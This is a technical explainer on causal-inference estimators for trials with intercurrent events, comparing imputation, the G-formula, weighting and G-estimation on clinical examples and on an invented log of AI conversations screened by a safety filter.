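| Method | Low-risk conversations | High-risk conversations | Total | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 95 recorded + 5 filled in | 400 recorded + 1,600 filled in | 2,100 | 10.5% |
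| G-formula | 1% of 10,000 = 100 | 20% of 10,000 = 2,000 | 2,100 | 10.5% |
| Weighting | 95 ÷ 0.95 = 100 | 400 ÷ 0.20 = 2,000 | 2,100 | 10.5% |

Weighting had to agree with the others here. Hernán and Robins prove that weighting and standardisation are the same calculation as long as positivity holds and no model has smoothed the numbers. Written for this problem, the proof takes one line:

$$E\!\left[\frac{I(R=0)\,Y}{P(R=0\mid L)}\right] = \sum_l \frac{1}{P(R=0\mid l)}\,E(Y\mid R=0,l)\,P(R=0\mid l)\,P(l) = \sum_l E(Y\mid R=0,l)\,P(l).$$

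Here $I(R=0)$ is 1 for a case that escaped and 0 otherwise. The probability of escaping appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If that probability is zero for some group, the first step divides by zero.

### Throwing away good data and getting it back

For an important class of models, the G-formula and imputation give exactly the same number, even though the G-formula replaces the real outcomes of 11,500 conversations with predictions and imputation keeps them. Bartlett expected his audience to balk at replacing real outcomes ("This seems crazy!") and thought the hesitation legitimate.

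The reason is a property of least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear regression. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that the prediction errors, multiplied by any term in the model and added up over the cases used for fitting, come to zero. If the model has an intercept and a term for treatment, two of these equations are

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i=0}\{Y_i - g(A_i,L_i)\} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i:\,R_i=0}A_i\{Y_i - g(A_i,L_i)\} = 0.$$

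Since A is either 0 or 1, the equation on the right says that the errors add up to zero in treatment group 1. Subtracting it from the equation on the left shows that they also add up to zero in group 0. So in each group the recorded outcomes of the cases without the event have the same total as their predictions:

$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=a,\,R_i=0} Y_i = \sum_{i:\,A_i=a,\,R_i=0} g(a,L_i).$$

Imputation uses the left side of this equation and the G-formula uses the right side. Both add the same predictions for the cases that had the event. Bartlett and Daniel give this proof and extend it to analyses that also adjust the final comparison for baseline covariates.

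The two estimates match even if the regression is badly wrong, so an analyst learns nothing about the regression from their agreement. For a single AI model, the regression has no treatment term, and an intercept is enough to make the estimates match. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same property when fitted by maximum likelihood. A random forest generally doesn't, so the two estimates can differ.

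The result also shows that trial statisticians had been using the G-formula for years under other names. The original analysis of the diabetes trial deleted every measurement taken after a patient started insulin, then fitted a mixed model, which is a regression for repeated measurements on the same patients. Olarte Parra and colleagues showed that this type of analysis is also a version of the G-formula.

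Comparing imputation or the G-formula with weighting is more informative, because weighting can go wrong for different reasons. In the 2021 simulations, all three methods were unbiased when their models were right. When the researchers left a squared term out of the outcome model, imputation and the G-formula became biased, while weighting stayed unbiased but its estimates varied far more from one simulated trial to the next. When they left the term out of the model for the event, only weighting was biased. All three methods failed when all the models were wrong. *Doubly robust* estimators combine the two kinds of model and need only one of them to be right.

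The evaluator can choose between weighting and outcome modelling according to which process is easier to model. A company that runs a filter knows a good deal about when it fires, probably more than it knows about what makes an answer harmful, which is a reason to use weighting. An outside researcher with a few hundred graded answers and no access to the filter may do better modelling the outcome.

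The choice mattered little on the real diabetes data. Olarte Parra and colleagues estimated how much further HbA1c would have fallen on dapagliflozin plus saxagliptin than on glimepiride if nobody had received insulin or stopped the assigned drug.

| Method | Covariates | Difference in HbA1c, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Treatment and HbA1c history | −0.119 | 0.062 |
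| Weighting | Treatment and HbA1c history | −0.105 | 0.063 |
| Imputation | The same, plus other baseline features, glucose and kidney function | −0.114 | 0.060 |
| Weighting | The same, plus other baseline features, glucose and kidney function | −0.082 | 0.072 |

The gaps between the methods are well within the standard errors, but this is only partly reassuring. Only 12.3% of the glimepiride group and 6.2% of the other group received insulin, so there were few outcomes on which the methods could differ, whereas the invented filter removes 42.5% of outcomes. Every row of the table also relies on exchangeability, so if doctors acted on unrecorded information, all four estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

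### A filter that checks every turn

So far the filter has had one chance to act. In a real conversation it can act at every turn, and what the user asks at turn 2 depends on what happened at turn 1.

Another invented log contains 10,000 two-turn conversations that all open with the same kind of request. The filter flags 4,000 of them at the first turn, effectively at random. In the other 6,000, the user reads the model's answer and asks a follow-up, which is ordinary in 4,500 cases and risky in 1,500. The filter then checks the follow-ups, and graders read the model's answers to those that pass.

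| Follow-up | Conversations reaching the second check | Unflagged there | Harmful second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,500 | 4,050 | 81 (2%) |
| Risky | 1,500 | 300 | 60 (20%) |

Without a flag at turn 1, a quarter of users ask a risky follow-up, so with the filter off throughout, the second answer would have been harmful in 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5% of conversations. Dividing the 141 harmful answers by the 4,350 conversations that passed both checks would give 3.2%.

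This calculation is a small case of the *sequential G-formula*. Write L₁ for everything on record before the first check (including whatever L₀ contained), L₂ for what the log adds before the second, and R₁ and R₂ for the two possible interventions. Then

$$E(Y^{a,0,0}) = \sum_{l_1}\sum_{l_2} E(Y\mid a, R_1=0, R_2=0, l_1, l_2)\;P(l_2\mid a, R_1=0, l_1)\;P(l_1\mid a).$$

The last factor can be the plain distribution of L₁ in each group because the trial assigned treatment at random. Bartlett describes the procedure as a simulation. The analyst fits one model for L₂, using only cases that escaped the first event, and another for Y, using only cases that escaped both. Then the computer takes each case's actual L₁, simulates the L₂ that would have followed without an event, feeds both into the model for Y, and averages the results. With linear models, there is no need to simulate. If the model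 for Y is $b_0 + b_1L_1 + b_2L_2$ and the model for L₂ is $c_0 + c_1L_1$, substituting one into the other gives a prediction of

$$b_0 + b_2c_0 + (b_1 + b_2c_1)L_1$$

for each case.

The assumptions now apply at each step. Among conversations the filter has not yet flagged, whether the next check flags one must be independent of its eventual outcome, given the record up to that point. Every such conversation must also have some chance of passing the next check.

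The middle factor of the formula, the distribution of L₂ without an earlier event, is easy to get wrong. Suppose that after a refusal at turn 1 most users back off, and only 200 of the 4,000 ask something risky next. An analyst who standardises in the ordinary way, over all 10,000 follow-ups, finds that 17% are risky and gets 0.83 × 2% + 0.17 × 20% = 5.1%. This calculation includes follow-ups that exist only because of the filter, so it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the filter.

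Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, demonstrate the same error on a made-up cohort of 15,000 people whose potential outcomes are known. The true risk with no exposure at either time point is 0.66. Ordinary standardisation gives 0.59 because it uses the share of all people who have the risk factor at the second time point (48%) instead of the share among those not exposed at the first (60%). The sequential G-formula gives 0.66.

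### Why adding the covariate to a regression doesn't help

Putting every intervention and every covariate from the full log into one regression can give a wrong estimate of the interventions' effect. Hernán and Robins show this with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV. A coin toss decides who gets treatment in the first month. In the second month, patients with a low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to get it. Treatment raises the CD4 count but has no effect on the final health score, so the correct difference between "always treat" and "never treat" is zero.

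The average score was 54.7 among people who were always treated and 68.0 among those who were never treated. The difference of −13.3 makes treatment look harmful, but this is ordinary confounding, since sicker patients got more treatment. Adjusting for the right covariate, by comparing only people with the same CD4 count, still gives the wrong answer, −8 at both levels of the count.

This happens because early treatment had already changed the count. If a patient's count is low despite treatment, the underlying immune damage is probably worse than in an untreated patient with the same count. Matching on the count therefore compares sicker treated patients with healthier untreated ones. A regression with the count as a covariate makes the same comparison, so it has the same bias. If the count had also affected the health score, holding it fixed would also hide any benefit the treatment produced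 by raising the count.

The sequential G-formula estimates how common each count would be under each treatment plan and averages the outcomes accordingly, rather than holding the count fixed. With early treatment, half of the patients have a high count and half a low one, so the average outcome is 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. Without early treatment, a quarter have a high count and the rest a low one, so the average is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. The difference is zero, which is the correct answer.

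The same thing would happen with a filter. A user who asks a risky question straight after a refusal is probably more determined than one who asks it in the ordinary course of a conversation. A regression that treats the two follow-ups alike will attribute to the refusal effects that are due to the kind of user who persists.

Olarte Parra and colleagues explain that trial statisticians can use plain imputation, even when patients can start insulin at any of several visits, because they delete all data recorded after the first such event. The remaining data all come from patients who have not yet started insulin, which is the scenario of interest, and the imputation models are fitted only to those data. The deletion must cover later covariates as well as later outcomes, so a glucose reading taken after the start of insulin has to go too. For a conversation flagged at turn 3, this means discarding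 the user's requests from turn 4 onwards along with the answers. If an evaluator removes the refusals but keeps the topics of the later turns, the filter's effects remain in the analysis.

Weighting also extends to several turns. Each case that escaped throughout gets the product of its weights at every check,

$$W_i = \prod_k \frac{1}{P(R_k=0\mid \text{record so far, no earlier event})}.$$

In the two-turn log, a conversation with a risky follow-up had a 60% chance of passing the first check and a 20% chance of passing the second, so its weight is 1/(0.6 × 0.2), or about 8.3. A conversation with an ordinary follow-up had a 90% chance of passing the second check, so its weight is 1/(0.6 × 0.9), or about 1.9. The weighted total is 500 + 150 = 650 harmful answers in 10,000 conversations, which is 6.5% again.

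These products grow quickly with the length of an agent run. If a classifier has a 5% chance of stopping an agent at each step, a run of 100 steps has about a 0.6% chance of finishing, so each finished run is weighted as about 170 runs. A single unusual run could change the estimate substantially. The sequential G-formula avoids these weights, but its models for the last steps are fitted to the same few finished runs.

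## How do the G-formula and G-estimation use data recorded afterwards?

The estimates so far don't use measurements taken after an intervention, even when they are available. Lasch, Guizzaro and Loh (2024), in *Comparison of g-estimation approaches for handling symptomatic medication at multiple timepoints*, think this wastes information. Their example is a two-year trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease. During the trial, patients can start a second medicine that improves their cognition without much effect on the disease itself. Patients on placebo decline faster and start the second medicine more often, so it hides part of the trial drug's benefit, as insulin does in the diabetes trial. Lasch and colleagues would keep the test scores recorded after a patient starts the second medicine and remove its effect from them, rather than delete those scores.

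### One model for everyone

The G-formula of the previous section fits the outcome model only to cases without the event. The *pooled* G-formula fits one model to everybody and includes the event as a term:

$$g(A,L,R) = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_L L + \beta_R R.$$

The analyst then predicts the outcome of every case with R set to 0, whether or not the case had the event, and averages the predictions:

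$$\hat E_{\text{pool}}(Y^{a,0}) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} g(a, L_i, 0).$$

An invented trial of 200 patients, loosely based on the diabetes trial, shows the arithmetic. L is HbA1c at an early visit and Y is HbA1c at the end.

| Treatment | Insulin | Patients | Average early HbA1c | Average final HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimepiride (A = 0) | No | 80 | 7.50 | 7.3 |
| Glimepiride (A = 0) | Yes | 20 | 9.00 | 7.6 |
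| Combination (A = 1) | No | 90 | 7.25 | 6.9 |
| Combination (A = 1) | Yes | 10 | 9.00 | 7.4 |

As measured, the final averages are 7.36 on glimepiride and 6.95 on the combination, a difference of −0.41. Suppose that least squares, applied to all 200 patients, gives

$$g(A,L,R) = 1.3 - 0.2A + 0.8L - 0.9R.$$

Early HbA1c averages 7.8 over the whole glimepiride group, so the predicted average without insulin is 1.3 + 0.8 × 7.8 = 7.54. For the combination group, the early average is 7.425 and the prediction is 1.1 + 0.8 × 7.425 = 7.04. The difference widens to −0.50 because insulin had been lowering HbA1c more in the glimepiride group.

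### How later outcomes reach the estimate

It isn't obvious what the 30 patients on insulin contributed to that −0.50. To find out, suppose the analyst lets every coefficient differ between patients with and without insulin:

$$g(A,L,R) = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_L L + R\,(\delta_0 + \delta_A A + \delta_L L).$$

Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the total squared error as small as possible. Writing γ for the sum of the matching β and δ, so that $\gamma_L = \beta_L + \delta_L$ and so on, that total splits into two parts:

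$$\sum_{i:\,R_i=0}(Y_i-\beta_0-\beta_A A_i-\beta_L L_i)^2 \;+ \sum_{i:\,R_i=1}(Y_i-\gamma_0-\gamma_A A_i-\gamma_L L_i)^2.$$

The predictions for a world without insulin use only the β coefficients, which appear only in the first sum. The patients on insulin affect only the second sum, so adding ten points to all their final readings would not change the estimate. In this case, the pooled G-formula reduces to the version that does not use later outcomes.

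If the analyst sets $\delta_L$ to zero, which assumes that early HbA1c has the same effect on final HbA1c in both groups, the coefficient $\beta_L$ appears in both sums, and data from the patients on insulin help to estimate it. Setting $\delta_A$ to zero lets the same data help to estimate the treatment's coefficient. Bartlett and Daniel show that later outcomes can make the estimate more precise only if the analyst assumes that some effect of the treatment or the covariates is the same with and without the event.

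With a single treatment group and a single covariate, the estimate has a simple form. Let $\bar Y_0$ and $\bar L_0$ be the averages among cases that escaped the event, and $\bar L$ the average of the covariate over all cases. Then

$$\hat E(Y^{r=0}) = \bar Y_0 + b\,(\bar L - \bar L_0),$$

where b is the slope of the outcome on the covariate. If the slope in the glimepiride group is 0.8, this gives 7.3 + 0.8 × (7.8 − 7.5) = 7.54 again. An analyst who uses only the cases without the event takes b from them alone. Pooling replaces it with a weighted average of the slopes in the two groups:

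$$b = \frac{S_0 b_0 + S_1 b_1}{S_0 + S_1}.$$

Here $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the slopes without and with the event, and each S is the sum of squared deviations of L from its average in that group. The later outcomes affect the estimate only through b, which the formula multiplies by the gap in average L between the cases without the event and all cases. If the doctors had prescribed insulin without regard to early HbA1c, this gap would be close to zero and the later data would have almost no influence. The later data have more influence when the event depended more strongly on L.

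In the full model, the effect of insulin on a patient's HbA1c is $\delta_0 + \delta_A A + \delta_L L$. Under the assumption of shared covariate effects, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_L$ are both zero, so insulin lowers HbA1c by the same amount in everybody, whichever drug they take and however high their HbA1c was at the start. That is a strong assumption about a medicine whose dose doctors adjust to the patient's blood sugar.

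Pooling can distort the estimate when the assumption is false, as it is in the log of 20,000 conversations. Among unflagged conversations, harmful answers are 19 percentage points more common in the high-risk group than in the low-risk group. Among flagged conversations there is no difference, because all of them got the same stock refusal. Pooling flagged and unflagged conversations gives a slope of about 14.8 points and lowers the estimated harm rate with the filter off from 10.5% to 9.1%, a drop due entirely to the refusals.

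Olarte Parra and colleagues describe the choice between the two versions as a trade-off, because fitting the model to everybody can increase precision but requires more assumptions. They point out that trial statisticians already make a similar trade-off when they fit one model to both treatment groups instead of a separate model to each.

### Subtracting the insulin

G-estimation looks like a different method, and it starts from the event rather than from the outcome without the event. Its simplest form has three steps.

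1. Fit the pooled model to everyone and take the coefficient of R as the event's effect. In the invented trial, it is −0.9.
2. Subtract that effect from the outcomes of the cases that had the event. This gives each case an *adjusted outcome*, $\tilde Y_i = Y_i - \hat\beta_R R_i$. A patient on insulin who finished at 7.1% gets an adjusted value of 8.0%, and a patient without insulin keeps the measured value.
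3. Compare the average adjusted outcomes of the treatment groups.

The average for the 20 glimepiride patients on insulin goes from 7.6 to 8.5, which brings the glimepiride group's average to 7.54. The combination group's average is 7.04, so the difference is −0.50, the same as with the pooled G-formula.

Bartlett and Daniel prove that this is no accident. To allow for models in which the event's effect varies, write the adjusted outcome as

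$$\tilde Y_i = Y_i - \{g(A_i,L_i,R_i) - g(A_i,L_i,0)\}.$$

The proof for imputation carries over to linear models with an intercept and a term for treatment, except that the errors in each treatment group now add up to zero over everybody. So

$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}\tilde Y_i = \underbrace{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}\{Y_i - g(a,L_i,R_i)\}}_{=\,0} + \sum_{i:\,A_i=a} g(a,L_i,0).$$

Dividing by $n_a$ gives the average adjusted outcome on the left and the pooled G-formula on the right.

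G-estimation includes each patient's own final reading in the adjusted outcomes, but this can add less information than it appears to. If the analyst fits separate coefficients to the patients with and without insulin, the errors also add up to zero among the patients on insulin in each treatment group. Adding ten points to all these patients' readings then raises the estimated effect of insulin by ten points, and subtracting that effect removes the ten points again. Keeping each patient's real outcome therefore adds no information unless the analyst makes an assumption about covariate effects, and it does not protect against a wrong assumption.

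In the real diabetes trial, Olarte Parra and colleagues applied both the G-formula and G-estimation and got broadly similar estimates and standard errors.

The second and third steps are needed because the treatment's coefficient in the first regression is only −0.2, less than half of the −0.50. As with the CD4 count in the HIV example, holding early HbA1c fixed excludes the part of the effect that came from changing it. The combination had lowered early HbA1c by 0.375 on average, which accounts for the other 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. Social scientists have the same problem when they try to separate a cause's direct effect from its effect through some later event. The DirectEffects software package handles it with a version of G-estimation that Acharya, Blackwell and Sen described in 2016. The last comparison in that version leaves out the covariates that the treatment has changed.

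### The drug's effect with and without insulin

A *controlled direct effect* is the effect a treatment would have if a later variable were held at the same value for everyone. The hypothetical estimand is a controlled direct effect with the event held at zero, so statisticians can estimate it with methods from the literature on direct effects, including those in *Estimation of Controlled Direct Effects* (Goetgeluk, Vansteelandt and Goetghebeur, 2008).

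A *structural nested direct effect model* is an equation for such effects. In its simplest form, it has one effect for both situations:

$$E(Y^{a,r} - Y^{0,r}) = \psi a \quad\text{for } r=0 \text{ and } r=1.$$

The treatment changes the average outcome by ψ whether everybody takes insulin or nobody does. A more flexible form lets the two effects differ:

$$E(Y^{a,r} - Y^{0,r}) = (\psi_0 + \psi_1 r)\,a.$$

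Here $\psi_0$ is the effect without insulin, which the hypothetical estimand asks for, and $\psi_0 + \psi_1$ is the effect with it.

The choice of form determines which cases an analyst can use to estimate the effect by weighting. The weights in the previous section applied only to cases without the event. Under the one-effect form, cases with the event are useful too, so the analyst weights every case by one over the probability of what happened to it. After weighting, insulin is unrelated to the covariates, and the analyst can compare the drugs separately among patients without insulin and patients with it. The estimate of ψ is an average of the two comparisons.

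Plain inverse probability weights give about equal weight to the drug comparisons with and without the event, however few patients had it. If the weighted difference is −0.5 without insulin and only −0.1 with it, because doctors raise the dose until most of the difference between the drugs has gone, the estimate is about −0.3. In the invented trial, 15% of the patients took insulin, and their results would have pulled the estimate almost halfway to zero. Unlike the pre-event methods, these weights also require every kind of patient to have some chance of getting insulin, including those whose blood sugar was never high enough to justify prescribing it.

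Under the more flexible form, the two comparisons estimate different quantities. The comparison among patients on insulin does not help estimate $\psi_0$, and Bartlett and Daniel show that the later outcomes drop out of the weighted estimator, leaving the weighted average from the previous section.

They don't necessarily drop out of estimators that also use a model of the outcome. A doubly robust estimator, for example, can take the form

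$$\hat E(Y^{a,0}) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}\left\{g(a,L_i,0) + \frac{1-R_i}{\pi_i}\,\bigl(Y_i - g(a,L_i,0)\bigr)\right\},$$

where $\pi_i$ is again the probability of escaping the event. The factor $1-R_i$ removes the outcome of every case that had the event. But the analyst also needs $g(a,L,0)$, the average outcome without the event at each value of the covariates, and may have fitted it to everybody. Bartlett and Daniel find that, under the flexible form, later outcomes enter these other estimators only at this point, in the estimation of the no-event averages. An analyst who lets the treatment's effect differ with and without insulin, but keeps a common slope for early HbA1c, is still relying on a shared covariate effect.

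### Adding the probability of the event

G-estimation with a plain regression relies on a correct outcome model. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Estimation of Controlled Direct Effects in Longitudinal Mediation Analyses with Latent Variables* (2020) and its supporting information. They developed it for a randomised study of physical activity, to separate the effect an intervention had by changing people's motivation to exercise from its other effects. The procedure for a single event is as follows.

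1. Model the event, for example with a logistic regression of R on A and L, and compute each case's predicted probability $\hat P_i$ of having it.
2. Regress the outcome on A, L, R and $\hat P$. The coefficient of R is the estimated effect of the event, $\hat\psi$.
3. Compute the adjusted outcomes $\tilde Y_i = Y_i - \hat\psi R_i$ and regress them on A.

Loh and colleagues estimate the standard error by resampling the cases many times with replacement and repeating the procedure on each sample. They do this because the standard error from the last regression alone leaves out the uncertainty in the subtracted effect.

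Adding $\hat P$ as a covariate helps because the regression then estimates the event's effect only from the part of $R$ that $\hat P$ doesn't account for. If the event model is right, this remainder, $R - P$, is the part of the event that the record can't predict. It is uncorrelated with the recorded covariates and with every function of them, including squared terms that the analyst forgot to put in the outcome model, so a wrong curve for the covariates doesn't distort the estimated effect.

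In a hypothetical example, 300 patients all take the same drug. Insulin lowers every patient's final HbA1c by 0.9, but the relation between early and final HbA1c is curved.

| Early HbA1c | Patients | Share who start insulin | Average final HbA1c without insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 10% | 7.0 |
| 8 | 100 | 20% | 7.2 |
| 9 | 100 | 80% | 8.6 |

The correct average without insulin is 7.60. A regression that draws a straight line through early HbA1c puts the effect of insulin at −0.68 instead of −0.9, because it mistakes part of the steep rise at the top for a failure of the insulin. The adjusted outcomes then average 7.52. If the analyst adds the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 as a covariate, the estimated effect is −0.9 and the average is 7.60. The outcome model is still a straight line in early HbA1c, and it no longer matters. (When the outcome model is already correct and contains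 all the predictors of the event model, Loh and colleagues note that the analyst can leave the probability out.)

According to the paper's abstract, unbiased estimation only requires a correct model for the average of either the mediator, here the event, or the outcome. That is right as long as the event has the same effect on everybody, as insulin did in the example. If the effect varies, write $\tau(A,L)$ for its average among cases with given covariates. In a large sample, the coefficient of R comes close to

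$$\frac{E\{P(1-P)\,\tau(A,L)\}}{E\{P(1-P)\}}.$$

This is an average of the effects that gives the most weight to cases with an even chance of the event and little weight to cases that nearly always have it. The subtraction in the third step requires the average effect over the cases that actually had the event, which gives the most weight to cases that nearly always have it. The two averages are equal if τ is constant, and otherwise only by coincidence.

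In the log of 20,000 conversations, the regression's estimate differs from the filter's average effect on flagged conversations. The filter flags 5% of low-risk conversations and 80% of high-risk ones. An evaluator can know both rates exactly, so the event model is perfect. With two risk groups, the probability of a flag is a relabelling of the risk group, and adding it to a regression that already contains the risk group changes nothing. If exchangeability holds, the filter prevents harmful answers in 1% of the low-risk conversations it flags and 20% of the high-risk ones. Its average effect over the 8,500 flagged conversations is −18.9 percentage points, but the regression gives −15.7 points. Subtracting the regression's figure from the outcome of every refusal adds about 1,330 harmful answers to the 495 on record, instead of the correct 1,605, and the estimated rate of harmful answers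 without the filter is again 9.1%.

Bartlett and Daniel likewise found in simulations that this estimator can be biased even when the event model is correct. The doubly robust estimator of the previous subsection uses the same probabilities but corrects the 9.1% to 10.5%, even with the same faulty outcome model. It does so by weighting the errors in the unflagged conversations, where the high-risk answers are more harmful than the outcome model predicts. An evaluator who trusts the event model would therefore do better to use its probabilities for weights than as a covariate in a regression with one common event effect. Letting the effect of the flag vary with the risk group also restores the 10.5%, but then the refusals cancel out, so using them makes no difference to the estimate.

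None of these estimators can correct for a missing covariate. If doctors also based their decisions on something nobody recorded, $R - P$ can still be related to the outcome through it, even when the event model matches how often they gave insulin at every recorded value of HbA1c.

### Events at several visits

Patients in the Alzheimer's trial can start the second medicine after six, twelve or eighteen months, and their final score comes at two years. Loh and colleagues' method handles these different start times by working backwards, and Lasch and colleagues describe the steps for the trial.

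The analyst begins with the patients who started the medicine at eighteen months. A first regression predicts the probability of starting then, given the score at that visit and any earlier start. A second regression relates the final score to the treatment, the eighteen-month score, the starts at all three visits and the predicted probability. The analyst subtracts the estimated effect of the eighteen-month start from the final scores of the patients who started then. The analyst then repeats both regressions for the twelve-month visit, using the adjusted scores in place of the final scores, and again for the six-month visit, using the scores adjusted for the twelve-month visit. Finally, the analyst compares the fully adjusted scores of the two treatment groups, usually with the baseline score as a covariate to increase precision.

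Working backwards matters when one event can make a later one more or less likely, as a refusal at turn 1 of a conversation can. The analyst removes the effect of the second refusal from the outcome before estimating the effect of the first, and so doesn't subtract it twice. Working backwards also means that G-estimation, unlike the sequential G-formula, needs no model of the later covariates, although it needs an estimate of the effect at every visit.

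Estimating each of those effects separately reduces precision, since few patients start the medicine at any one visit. Lasch and colleagues therefore propose averaging either the effects on the score at the next visit or the effects on the final score. Both versions are much more precise in their simulations. Averaging is sound only if the medicine works equally well whenever a patient starts it, which requires it to reach its full effect within six months and keep it until the end of the trial. Lasch and colleagues think this is reasonable for a medicine that changes the symptoms but not the disease. The assumption would be harder to justify for an agent whose commands a classifier can block at any step, since a block at step 3 may change everything the agent does afterwards, while one at step 300 may only stop it from tidying up.

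## How much precision do later data buy, and how much bias do they risk?

Bartlett and Daniel considered a simple trial in which patients can have the event at only one point and the analyst adjusts for a single covariate. They worked out how much precision the analyst gains from later outcomes if covariate effects are shared, and how much bias the analyst risks if they are not.

### The most that later data can add

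Suppose the pooled model is correct, and the treatment and the covariate have the same variances and covariance among patients with and without the event. In a large trial of n patients, half of them in each group, the variance of the estimated treatment effect (the square of its standard error) is 1/n times

$$\frac{\sigma^2\kappa}{P(R=0)} + 2\beta_L^2\{\text{Var}(L\mid A=0)+\text{Var}(L\mid A=1)\}$$

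if the analyst leaves out the later outcomes, and 1/n times

$$\sigma^2\kappa + 2\beta_L^2\{\text{Var}(L\mid A=0)+\text{Var}(L\mid A=1)\}$$

if the analyst uses them. Here σ² is the variation in outcomes that the treatment, the covariate and the event leave unexplained, and $\beta_L$ is the slope of the outcome on the covariate. Writing d for the difference in average L between the treatment groups,

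$$\kappa = \frac{\text{Var}(L\mid R) - 2d\,\text{Cov}(A,L\mid R) + d^2\,\text{Var}(A\mid R)}{\text{Var}(A\mid R)\,\text{Var}(L\mid R)-\text{Cov}(A,L\mid R)^2}.$$

The term with κ reflects uncertainty about the regression coefficients. It is larger for an analyst who leaves out the later outcomes, because that analyst estimates the coefficients from fewer patients. The term with $\beta_L$ reflects chance differences in the covariate between the two groups. Both analysts average their predictions over the covariates of all patients, so later outcomes can't reduce this term.

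Later outcomes therefore help most when $\beta_L$ is zero and the covariate affects the outcome only through the event. The variance is then multiplied by P(R=0). If 30% of patients have the event, using their later outcomes reduces the variance as much as enlarging the trial by 43%. But in this case the covariate isn't a confounder, so the analyst didn't need to adjust for it.

The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If the power is p without the later outcomes, then in the best case it rises to

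$$\Phi\!\left(-1.96 + \frac{1.96+\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{P(R=0)}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A trial with 80% power goes up to 91.8% if 30% of patients have the event, and to 86.0% if 15% do. Bartlett and Daniel call 15% quite typical in their experience. Six points of power is worth having if it is free, but few sponsors would stake a trial on an untested assumption to get it.

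(The published paper has a plus sign in front of the middle term of κ and lacks the second 1.96 in the power formula. Both look like misprints. With the plus sign, the largest standard error in the simulations below would be 0.210 instead of 0.167, and without the second 1.96, the power of 91.8% would be 17%.)

### Leaving out one interaction

Bartlett and Daniel then simulated 10,000 trials of 500 patients for each of five event rates. The control group's event rate ranged from 20% to 60%, and the treatment group's was always 10 percentage points lower.

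In the first set of simulations, the pooled model was correct and neither method showed noticeable bias. At the highest event rate, later outcomes cut the standard error from 0.167 to 0.134. The term with κ fell from 9.0 to 4.1, but the term with $\beta_L$ stayed at 5.0, so the total variance fell by only about a third. At the lowest event rate, the standard error fell from 0.136 to 0.131.

The second set added an interaction between the event and the covariate, so the slope of the outcome on the covariate was 1 for patients without the event and 1.5 for those with it. The pooled model still assumed one slope for all patients. The method that used only patients without the event was unaffected because its model was still correct for them.

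The *mean squared error* combines bias and precision in one measure. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. The values below follow from the biases and standard errors in the paper.

| Patients with the event, both groups | Standard error, later data left out | Bias, pooled | Standard error, pooled | Mean squared error, later data left out | Mean squared error, pooled |
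|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.168 | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.085 |
| 45% | 0.157 | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 35% | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.109 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 15% | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

Pooling does worse in every row, by a factor of three in the top row. It also loses most of its gain in precision. In the bottom two rows, the pooled estimate is biased and also has the larger standard error, because a wrong model adds noise.

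The largest bias is easy to check by hand. The pooled slope is roughly an average of 1 and 1.5, with 55% of the weight on patients who had the event, so it is too high by 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. The estimate multiplies this slope by the difference in average L between the groups, which is 0.9 in this simulation, so its bias is about 0.275 × 0.9, or 0.25. With this bias and a standard error of 0.158, a 95% confidence interval would contain the right answer only about two-thirds of the time. Adding the predicted probability of the event to the regression, as Loh and colleagues do, barely changed the bias, which was 0.247.

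The error made the treatment look better here, but it can also do the opposite. Insulin probably lowers HbA1c most in patients whose HbA1c starts high, which would make the slope flatter among patients who take it. Pooling would then understate the benefit that a better drug produces by lowering early HbA1c.

In this example, the interaction of 0.5 is large, and a competent analyst would test for it before pooling. But at the highest event rate, a similar calculation suggests that pooling would have had the smaller mean squared error if the interaction had been below about 0.2. With 500 patients, a standard test would miss an interaction of 0.2 about four times in ten, so the test is least reliable near the point where the decision changes. An analyst who finds the interaction and adds it to the model also loses most of the benefit of using the later outcomes.

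A smaller trial favours pooling, because variance grows as the sample shrinks and bias does not. In the top row of the table, pooling at 500 patients reduces variance by 0.0033 but adds 0.0605 in squared bias. If the bias stayed fixed and the variance grew in proportion to 1/n, pooling would give a lower mean squared error only below roughly 27 patients. That is too few to fit these models, so in practice pooling would not reduce the error at any sample size.

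### Alzheimer's trials

Lasch and colleagues provide the best evidence for using later data. They simulated their two-year Alzheimer's trial with 154 patients, enough for a nominal power of 90%. The outcome was the ADAS-Cog 13, a test of memory and other cognitive functions scored from 0 to 85, with higher scores being worse. The simulated drug halved the rate of decline, producing a true difference of −5.83 points at two years.

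| Method | Bias | Standard deviation of the estimates | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, scores after the second medicine deleted | 0.86 | 2.30 | 58% |
| G-estimation, separate effect for each visit | 0.12 | 1.99 | 85% |
| G-estimation, averaging the effects on the next visit's score | 0.05 | 1.83 | 89% |
| G-estimation, averaging the effects on the final score | 0.06 | 1.91 | 89% |

This gain is much bigger than Bartlett and Daniel's formulas would predict. About half of it comes from bias in the mixed model, which understated the drug's benefit by 15%. With the same spread and no bias, the mixed model's power would have been about 72%.

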